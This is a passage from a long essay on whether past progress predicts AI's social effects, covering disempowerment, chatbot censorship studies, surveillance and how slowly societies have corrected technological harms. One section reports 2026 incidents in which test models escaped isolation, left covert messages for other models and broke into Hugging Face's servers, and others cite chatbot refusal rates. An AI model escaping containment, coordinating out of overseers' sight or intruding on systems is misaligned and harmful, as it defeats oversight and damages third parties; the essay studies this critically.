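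Others hope that everyone will have a personal AI that understands the law, negotiates for them and warns them when a policy would hurt them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but both sides rely on human thinking, and a clever individual can sometimes win. With AI, the side that can buy more computing power may nearly always win. A company's AI systems could also coordinate more easily than the personal AIs of a million customers who want different things.

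A reader suggested that the government could instead give every citizen an equally capable AI and let the AIs debate as a parliament as large as the population. That would solve the problem of unequal computing power, but only if the government already wanted to treat its citizens equally. Personal AI might help people defend the power they have, but it is unlikely to give them power that the state has decided to take away.

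### The chicken comparison

A 2026 essay named this family of arguments the "Darwinian honeymoon". Competition at first benefits the creatures it uses, because the easiest way to get more from them is to give them what they want. Later, competitors find more efficient methods that don't depend on the creatures' welfare. In the essay's example, people protected chickens from predators, fed them, and spread them around the world. For a long time farmers had to let the birds roam, because they fell ill when crowded together indoors. Then vitamin D in their feed replaced sunlight, vaccines and antibiotics controlled disease, and farmers could pack them into sheds.

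If the honeymoon idea is right, two centuries of improvement are weak evidence about what comes next. Suppose we think lasting progress and a honeymoon are equally likely, and that the chance of seeing two good centuries is 90 per cent if progress will last and 80 per cent if it is a honeymoon. Seeing them raises the probability of lasting progress only from 50 to about 53 per cent. The record favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation.

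The author took the essay's facts from an AI model and had another copy of the same model check them, so they need a closer look. The essay dates the domestication of chickens to about seven thousand years ago. Joris Peters and colleagues re-examined bones from more than 600 sites in 2022 and found no certain domestic chickens before about 1650 BCE. The essay also suggests that there were perhaps a billion chickens by 1700, though no one counted them at the time. About 600 million people were alive then, so the estimate implies roughly 1.7 chickens per person. That is more than the 1.3 in 1961, so the estimate is probably too high.

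Its account of modern farming is mostly accurate but too general. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks each year, and birds bred for meat reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. But not all laying hens live in battery cages. The European Union has banned the barest kind since 2012, and about 40 per cent of American hens were living outside cages by 2024. The errors of date and number do not affect the argument, which depends on the broadly true claim that farmers could crowd birds together only after learning to keep them alive indoors.

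It is less clear that chickens ever had good lives. One reader objected that they never did, because their comfort depended entirely on owners who did not care about them. That makes chickens a weaker example, but it also strengthens the essay's warning, because it implies that people are secure only as long as they have some power of their own.

Chickens are also an odd example of creatures that nobody needs, because farmers need them more than ever. Farmers just no longer need them to be healthy and free to move. Horses better illustrate the fear that people will become redundant. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work.

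People, unlike chickens or horses, own property, write laws and build the machines that might replace them. The essay's author calls this the big counterargument. Another reader pointed out that competition did not reshape the chicken by itself. Farmers chose to breed birds for meat and ignored their suffering. For the comparison to hold, an AI system, a company or a small group of rulers would have to gain similar power over people. The comparison shows what can happen to creatures without power, but estimating the chance that people will lose theirs requires other evidence.

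### What would favour either side

The most useful evidence will come from countries where people's work loses value while they can still vote. If people are protected because they are needed, governments should become less generous and less responsive as wages' share of income shrinks. If institutions and values are enough to protect people, voters should be able to win a share of the new wealth.

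The evidence so far is mixed. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers after the Second World War to about a tenth. These changes fit the pessimists' account. But much of continental Europe adopted the same technology without a rise in earnings inequality, though Boix adds that avoiding this rise meant little or no job growth. So politics could still change who gained, at least while automation was limited.

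Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring several things as AI spreads, including the share of major business decisions that AI systems make, how complicated new laws become, and whether elections still change policy. It would also help to track how many human soldiers and police a government needs to stay in power. If that number fell sharply while courts and elections still restrained the government, Garfinkel's argument would look much weaker.

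Generous benefits alone would not show that people can keep their gains when their work isn't needed, because a ruler can grant benefits and later withdraw them, as in the Gulf. A better test would be whether people living without wages could vote for higher taxes on AI companies, over the companies' opposition, and the government would then collect the money. There would be strong evidence for the pessimists' view if a rich democracy kept holding elections but let the incomes of people without work fall while its economy grew quickly. No country has yet automated enough work to provide either test.

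## AI as a means of expression and of censorship

People whose work loses its value can still defend themselves by speaking, publishing and organising. A new communication technology makes this easier, but it also changes how easy it is for others to watch speakers and silence them. Printing and the internet did both, and neither was enough by itself to secure freedom of speech.

### Printing and the internet

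Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar estimates that the price of books had fallen by two-thirds by 1500. From 1517, printers spread Martin Luther's attacks on the Catholic Church far faster than scribes could have copied them. But a press was heavy and needed type, paper and several workers, so the authorities could find a press more easily than a scribe. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of almost all printing, and in return the guild searched workshops for illegal books. England's licensing law lapsed only in 1695, about 240 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, partly because members of Parliament disliked the guild's monopoly.

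The internet made publishing nearly free, but it also gave censors far more to read. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in early 2011, before censors had reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors mainly removed posts that might help bring people together, for example at a protest, even if the posts supported the government. Scathing criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to be removed.

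These data are from before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, and he has been harsher towards critics. The data also can't show what people were too afraid to write.

In 2011 censors did most of this work by hand. A single site might employ up to 1,000 censors, and the state had another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. Software could block banned words, but people replaced them with puns. "River crab", for example, sounds like the Chinese for "harmonious", a word from an official slogan. Only a person who understood the pun could delete it. AI systems can now understand many such puns.

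### What people use AI to say

AI helps people who can already publish but lack some skill. A farmer can use it to put a complaint into official language, and a parent who can't program can use it to build a website for a school campaign.

In a 2025 working paper, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, studied how people used ChatGPT. By July of that year, about 700 million people were using it every week. Roughly a quarter of their messages concerned writing, and about two-thirds of those asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. Programming made up about 4 per cent of messages, and the share concerning images and other media rose from 2 to 7 per cent within a year.

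So most people who wanted help with writing started from their own words, which supports the claim that AI helps them express themselves. But these figures don't show whether anyone else read the results, and much of the writing was for work.

People also use chatbots to get information. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in five American voters had asked a chatbot about elections and politics. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that the European Commission now treats ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". That legal category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

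### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second group could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

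Access to one idea raised the ratings for novelty by 5.4 per cent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 per cent. Ratings for usefulness, which meant roughly whether the story could become a published book, rose by 3.7 per cent with one idea and 9.0 per cent with five. Doshi and Hauser measured creativity by asking people for ten words as different from one another as possible. The less creative writers gained most. With five ideas, raters judged their stories up to 26.6 per cent better written, about level with those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

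Doshi and Hauser measured variety with software that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning, comparing each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea made stories more alike by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. Readers as a group therefore got less variety, even though each writer did better by using AI.

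All these writers used the same model, but using different models might not have made their ideas much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

A newer experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied how much of the creative work people left to AI. Stories written without AI mixed 3.45 genres on average, compared with 4.07 in the group that left the most to AI. But as AI did more, the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. So a story can become more varied while readers learn less about its writer.

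AI suggestions can also favour one culture or opinion. In a 2025 study, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 Indians and Americans write with or without AI suggestions, and found that the suggestions made the Indians' writing more American. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write on whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side argued for that side more often, and their views in a later survey leaned the same way.

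These experiments gave everyone a writing task, so they leave out people who would never have written anything without AI. Nobody knows whether such people would add more variety than shared suggestions take away. The finding about opinions is more worrying, because whoever sets the slant of a popular assistant could influence millions of people who believe they are only getting help with their wording.

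### Cheaper surveillance

Suppose a social network receives 100 million posts a day and a censor can read 5,000 of them. Reading them all would take 20,000 censors. If a post is 100 tokens long and a small language model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the model can read them all for 1,000 dollars a day. It would make mistakes, but a government that doesn't mind deleting harmless posts could accept them. In 2023, before prices fell to such levels, Freedom House found that more than 20 countries already required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove speech their governments disliked.

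AI has also made it cheaper to watch people in the street. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition software and found that police bought more of it in the three months after unrest.

The researchers used the weather to test whether the software worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and this would distort a simple comparison between places with and without it. Some weather conditions make protests more likely, and those conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of government did not have this effect. Police forces that bought more of the software also hired fewer staff afterwards, which supports the worry that rulers will depend on fewer people to keep order.

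The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of their first police contract after unrest, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for private customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, though the researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can strengthen each other, but they do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their evidence covers one technology in one country, and a government that faced independent courts might not be able to use the technology the same way.

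Democracies restrict expression too, often in response to real harms from AI. Vesteinsson reports that new rules on AI-generated content mostly had narrow aims, such as preventing impersonation, harassment and harm to children, but that officials abused some of them. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) gives two examples from the same Freedom House survey. India reduced the deadline for platforms to remove content from 36 hours to three when the authorities flag it. Mexican authorities arrested two online journalists under a law on AI-generated images and voices, although the law exempts journalism.

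Three hours leaves little time to check whether a video is satire, so a platform that fears a penalty will probably delete it. In the United States, the free-speech group FIRE is tracking bills in 14 states that would make some AI depictions of politicians a crime.

Freedom House's country findings deserve somewhat more caution this year because, after losing American government funding, it could no longer work with local researchers in every country it covers.

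### Which subjects chatbots avoid

Censors usually delete a post after someone has written it, but a chatbot can refuse to help write it, and only the user sees the refusal.

How often chatbots refuse controversial requests varies by subject. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested eight popular chatbots on lawful but controversial requests and found that outright refusals had become rare, though some chatbots argued against what the user had asked for (*AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test*, 2025). Other tests have found many more refusals on some subjects, especially Chinese politics.

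China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that endangers the state's image or national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models released between 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the others refused less than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

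The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology cannot explain it. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before the rules took effect. But it was developed at a university, which might also explain why it refused less often.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28 per cent of those set in an invented place. The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities. Four American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of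 those set in the foreign democracy.

The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33 per cent of requests for help with stating an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in *support* of the government. This matches what King and colleagues found among human censors in 2011.

But the chatbots were stricter about criticism than those censors had been. Averaged across all three settings, they refused 42 per cent of requests that merely expressed opposition. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four recognised 95 per cent of the time that such criticism was not an attempt to mobilise people. One possible reason for refusing it anyway is that a company risks punishment if it allows too much but risks little by blocking too much. These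 refusals may also harm the government, which can learn from complaints about corrupt officials.

The refusal counts miss some of the restrictions. When asked in Chinese, the models refused outright less often, and the gap between China and the foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20. But they dodged the request in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent of their English answers.

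Western companies' models also avoid criticising repressive governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes a 2026 test of ten models. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about the authorities in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The requests came from Australia, where none of the five restrictive governments has legal power.

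| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| *Average of all ten models* | 14% | 34% |

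The Oversight Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, deliberate rules or excessive caution. Home-country law cannot be the whole explanation, because two models from Google behaved very differently. The models also refused many requests about Taiwan, even though speech there is free, so some may have avoided anything that touches on China. Companies replace their models often, and several of those tested are already out of date.

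Chatbots can also slant the answers they do give. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Favourability varied with the region a model came from and the language of the question. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which also tested questions about political figures, found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian. Some refusals in that test occurred only because a model did not know who the person was.

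### Amodei's hope and the case against it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made an optimistic case for AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to expect the same for democracy, because AI also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wanted democracies to gain a lead in AI, partly by limiting their rivals' access to advanced chips. They could then help people under dictatorships organise by giving them uncensored AI that their rulers could not block. Within democracies, he thought AI could make courts fairer and help citizens find common ground.

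Amodei wrote that people who want AI to favour democracy "are going to have to fight for that outcome". Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, calls the passage true and inspiring but also part of a campaign by AI companies against regulation. Amodei's company stands to gain if democracies race ahead in AI. His hope that AI will favour democracy depends on political choices, so past progress gives it little support.

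He was more worried in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He warned that a government with powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with it. He was most concerned about China's ruling party, but he thought democracies and AI companies could abuse the technology too. He argued that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people.

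Pessimists can add that AI may reduce the cost of controlling a government's critics more than it reduces the critics' cost of speaking. Before AI, anyone with a phone could already publish for almost nothing, but watching everyone was still expensive because it took so many people. Governments can also use AI to bury criticism under invented posts. And AI is arriving when protection for expression is already falling in more countries than it is rising.

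This argument is weaker for people who lacked the language or skill to say what they wanted, since AI helps them a great deal to say it. It is also weaker where the law stops the state from using data it could easily collect. It is strongest for organisers in autocracies, whom governments already tried hardest to silence.

### Owners, open models, competition and law

Whoever runs a popular model can quickly change what it tells people. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Governments can also pressure the owners. In February 2026 Amodei refused to let the American defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A company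 can therefore act as a check on a government, but its owners could change their minds or give in.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, make users less dependent on any one company. They work on a private computer even when a government cuts off the internet, although a person without a connection still can't publish what they write. Other developers can also remove a model's restrictions. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. But users who download the original get any restrictions its developer trained into it, so an open model can spread censorship until someone finds and removes those restrictions.

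Competition helps people who are free to switch. According to the Oversight Board's figures, someone whose request Claude Sonnet 4 refused could have got the same flyer from Grok 4 Fast. Competition does much less for political speech in China, where the government has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023 and Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot to the public. Calvet-Bademunt points out that a strict law in one large market can also change the answers people get in another, because many companies apply the same policies worldwide.

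The legal risk comes from older laws as well as new AI laws. In the 12 countries and regions that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues studied, governments often controlled chatbots with older laws on national security or propaganda against the state. Courts that protect speech in general are therefore likely to matter more than any special rule for AI. The Oversight Board also wants companies to publish government demands and tell users when a law or official pressure has affected an answer. That would make censorship of chatbot answers as visible as the deletion of a post, at least in countries where the government allows such notices.

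## Whether societies correct the harms of new technology in time

Censorship by chatbot and falling wages would be less worrying if societies reliably noticed and corrected such harms. Many optimists think they do. They argue that past progress came from people noticing and solving problems, including those caused by earlier inventions, and that people can do the same with AI. This is a better argument than extending a trend, because it could still hold after AI has changed how people live and work. But even a society that is good at correcting harms can act too late.

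### Deutsch, Crawford and Danaher on solving problems

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that Human Progress quotes, that any physical change either breaks a law of nature or is "achievable, given the right knowledge". If a change were impossible no matter what people knew, he reasons, that limit would itself be a testable regularity in nature. He concludes that only the laws of physics and a lack of knowledge can prevent people from solving a problem. Deutsch also thinks that every solution creates new problems, so people should expect better problems rather than none.

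Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't establish how soon problems will be solved. A disease may be curable in principle, but patients can still die before anyone finds the cure. People may also fail to use knowledge they already have.

Crawford, in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, gives historical evidence for an attitude he calls "solutionism". When electricity reached American buildings, fire insurers suffered losses they could not explain. By the early 1890s they had traced the losses to faulty products and wiring. They paid for a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance by 1923. Crawford counts this work as part of progress rather than an obstacle to it.

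Crawford argues that people now look for harm earlier. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans. A 1938 law required drug companies to test for safety, but government scientists needed another two decades to work out how to do it well. By contrast, geneticists paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975, when their technique was still confined to laboratories. Crawford sees the testing of AI models before release as part of the same trend.

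Crawford's examples are mostly successes, so they don't show how often people fail to correct harms in time. In an earlier Roots of Progress essay, *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he concedes that under the old method "people had to die before safety measures were put in place". He adds that people can also overcorrect, citing nuclear power as a technology that excessive caution has held back.

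Danaher asks for less. His modest optimism consists of four claims:

1. It is reasonable to believe that technology can help the good to prevail.
2. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together.
3. People who believe they can succeed are more likely to do what success requires.
4. People should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it.

For the third claim, Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they felt able to influence their health. But a patient has a personal reason to act, whereas someone who believes that humanity can make AI safe may still leave the work to others. Danaher gives people a good reason to work on AI safety, but he does little to show that they will succeed.

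### How long correction has taken

To correct a harm, people have to notice it, trace it to its cause, agree on a response and then enforce it. The delay matters most when the harm is growing quickly. If it doubles every *T* years and correction takes *D* years, then by the time it is corrected it has grown by a factor of

2^(*D* / *T*)

Institutions that respond fast enough to the harms of one technology can be far too slow for another. If they take ten years to respond, a harm that doubles every decade will be twice as large by then, while one that doubles every year will be about a thousand times as large.

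| Harm | First clear warning | Main legal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American road deaths | 1899, first recorded death | 1966, federal safety law | 67 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1924, deaths of factory workers | 1973, American limits on lead | 49 years |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974, scientists' warning | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

According to the American non-profit National Safety Council, about 18 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 1923. The figure was between five and six in 1966 and is now a little over one. It fell about as fast before the 1966 federal law as after it, so no single measure explains the decline. Crawford mentions seat belts, traffic lights, divided highways, driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving. People could make these improvements one at a time because crashes were visible and their immediate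 cause was usually clear. About 40,000 Americans a year still die on the roads, partly because they drive much more than they did in 1923.

Lead was much harder to deal with, because its effects on the public were invisible and the companies that knew most about it profited from it. Petrol containing a lead compound, which made engines run more smoothly, went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For about forty years after that, scientists funded by the industry did most of the research and maintained that the exhaust was harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

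American regulators ordered refiners to start reducing lead in petrol in 1973, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new smog limits. The average blood lead level of young American children has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 97 years after workers making the lead additive died in New Jersey.

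The response to ozone damage was much quicker. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments ended nearly all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

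Phasing out CFCs was easier because fairly few companies made them and those companies could develop substitutes. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch. Enforcement has also worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. United Nations scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

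These three cases make the record look better than it is, because people eventually acted effectively in all of them. Carbon dioxide is a counterexample. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1965, and emissions reached a record sixty years later. Scientists identified the harm and its cause long ago, but almost everyone was burning fossil fuels, and substitutes were expensive until recently.

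### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why corrections so often come late. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1925 drivers could easily have done without leaded petrol, but the clearest evidence was of harm to factory workers. By 1965 there was much better evidence of harm to the public, but carmakers had designed a generation of engines around the fuel.

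Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still change after they discover a mistake. For AI, that might mean keeping staff who can do a job without it, or avoiding dependence on one supplier. Crawford also hopes that AI systems will check one another's work, since they could keep up with more activity than human inspectors could handle. He warns that this requires several different models, because copies of the same model might cover for one another.

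Testing before release partly addresses Collingridge's dilemma, because developers can look for harm while a model is still easy to change. But this works only if the tests themselves are safe, and several tests in 2026 were not.

### When models under test broke into real companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

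| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | A model in training leaves a message for other models, although they are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team closes some gaps without understanding what the messages mean |
| 11–12 July | Models break into Hugging Face's servers |
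| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

After the alert, OpenAI took one day to trace the cause and another to disclose it, which is extremely fast compared with the response to leaded petrol. Recognising the problem took much longer. Staff had seen warning signs almost eight weeks before the alert, but the people in charge of security did not understand how serious they were. Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI system had attacked it but not which model.

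OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and tightened its isolation and monitoring of models. Outside pressure may have helped get the details published. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes this pressure three days after the disclosure, when OpenAI had promised a report but would not give a date. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day as OpenAI's report.

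Other organisations had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* says that Meta, the testing company Irregular and the British government's AI institute had such accidents too, and complains that the industry knew this could happen but had not taken basic precautions. So although experts had foreseen the harm, the industry acted to prevent it only after the accidents.

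The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that people should welcome small accidents like the Hugging Face incident because they learn from them. It compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread out of control in November 1988 and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A national emergency response team was announced five weeks later and began with four part-time workers. The international network that formed around such teams took until about 2005 to build.

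The comparison supports the optimists' view that people respond to the harms of new technology, but not that they will respond fast enough to the harms of AI. Both incidents were also accidents, and the people responsible could explain what had happened, whereas someone who deliberately sends AI agents to attack a company will not publish a technical report about it.

Public attention is also unreliable. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety a year since 2023 and attributes the latest, in September, to the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. Alarm can start a response, but enforcement depends on people who keep working after news coverage fades.

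### What three state laws require

Some American states are making parts of this process compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that this is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

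The reporting rules might not have made the Hugging Face incident public sooner. California's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so it does not run while staff fail to recognise one. The law's definition of a critical incident mainly covers catastrophes and losses of control that kill or injure someone. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and whether the Hugging Face incident counts may depend on how one reads that clause.

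Independent audits could do more, because an outsider might notice weak monitoring before an accident. Fines are a weaker incentive, because a fine of one million dollars is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer that New York's law covers. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost much more.

### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that societies will have time to adapt to AI. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" even though both transformed the economy. A new AI method changes little until companies turn it into products and people and organisations then change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Electricity hardly raised productivity for nearly forty years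 after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Companies may compete by spending less on safety, as the owners of mines and steamboats once did, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation ends such races by making companies pay for accidents. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and they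 accept that a very powerful company could do enormous damage before it went out of business.

The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption better than their view of risk. AI has become much better at freelance projects, but it has so far increased coding activity far more than software releases. They predicted this gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. The historian Lee Vinsel makes a similar observation about everyday life in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describing people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

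Slow adoption does not protect against accidents in a developer's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, not its development, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals, who can attack a hospital with AI whether or not the hospital has adopted it.

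Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary engineering would have prevented the accident. They recommend giving each AI system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, and the complaint about missing precautions supports that advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The incidents of 2026 show that developers cannot always wait for adoption to reveal what goes wrong, but don't settle that disagreement.

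Defenders of the normal-technology view have also qualified it and called for institutional reform. In July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions still limit how fast AI can change society but need serious reform. They consider resilience, which includes the ability to limit damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Slow institutions delay AI's effects only where AI has to pass through them, as a new drug has to pass through clinical trials, and elsewhere they delay only the correction of harms.

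### When correction works

The historical cases suggest that four conditions must hold for a society to correct a harm. People must be able to see the harm, it must spread slowly compared with their response, they must be able to reverse it or at least stop it from growing, and someone must have both the power and a motive to act. Road deaths met these conditions fairly well. With leaded petrol, for about half a century, people could not see the harm and no one had both the power and a motive to act. People could see the harm from CFCs only because scientists could measure the ozone layer, and that harm is still slow to reverse.

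AI meets these conditions for only some harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, users can report it, journalists can reproduce it and lawsuits give the company a motive to act. The company can change every copy it runs within days, much faster than a carmaker can recall cars, but it cannot change open models that people have already downloaded. Slanted answers are more like lead, because each user sees only a few of them and the company that could measure the slant may not want to.

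Falling wages would show up in official statistics, but the people who lost income would need enough power to make others act. Some harms could also be irreversible, and correction would then come too late.

AI could also damage people's ability to correct any kind of harm. Patterson could publish his findings although the lead industry disliked them. Voters and legislators could force carmakers to reduce smog, and Hugging Face could announce without anyone's permission that it had been attacked. If AI made it easier to silence critics, or made governments less dependent on their citizens, people would find it harder to correct its other harms.

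## What past progress says about catastrophes that have not happened

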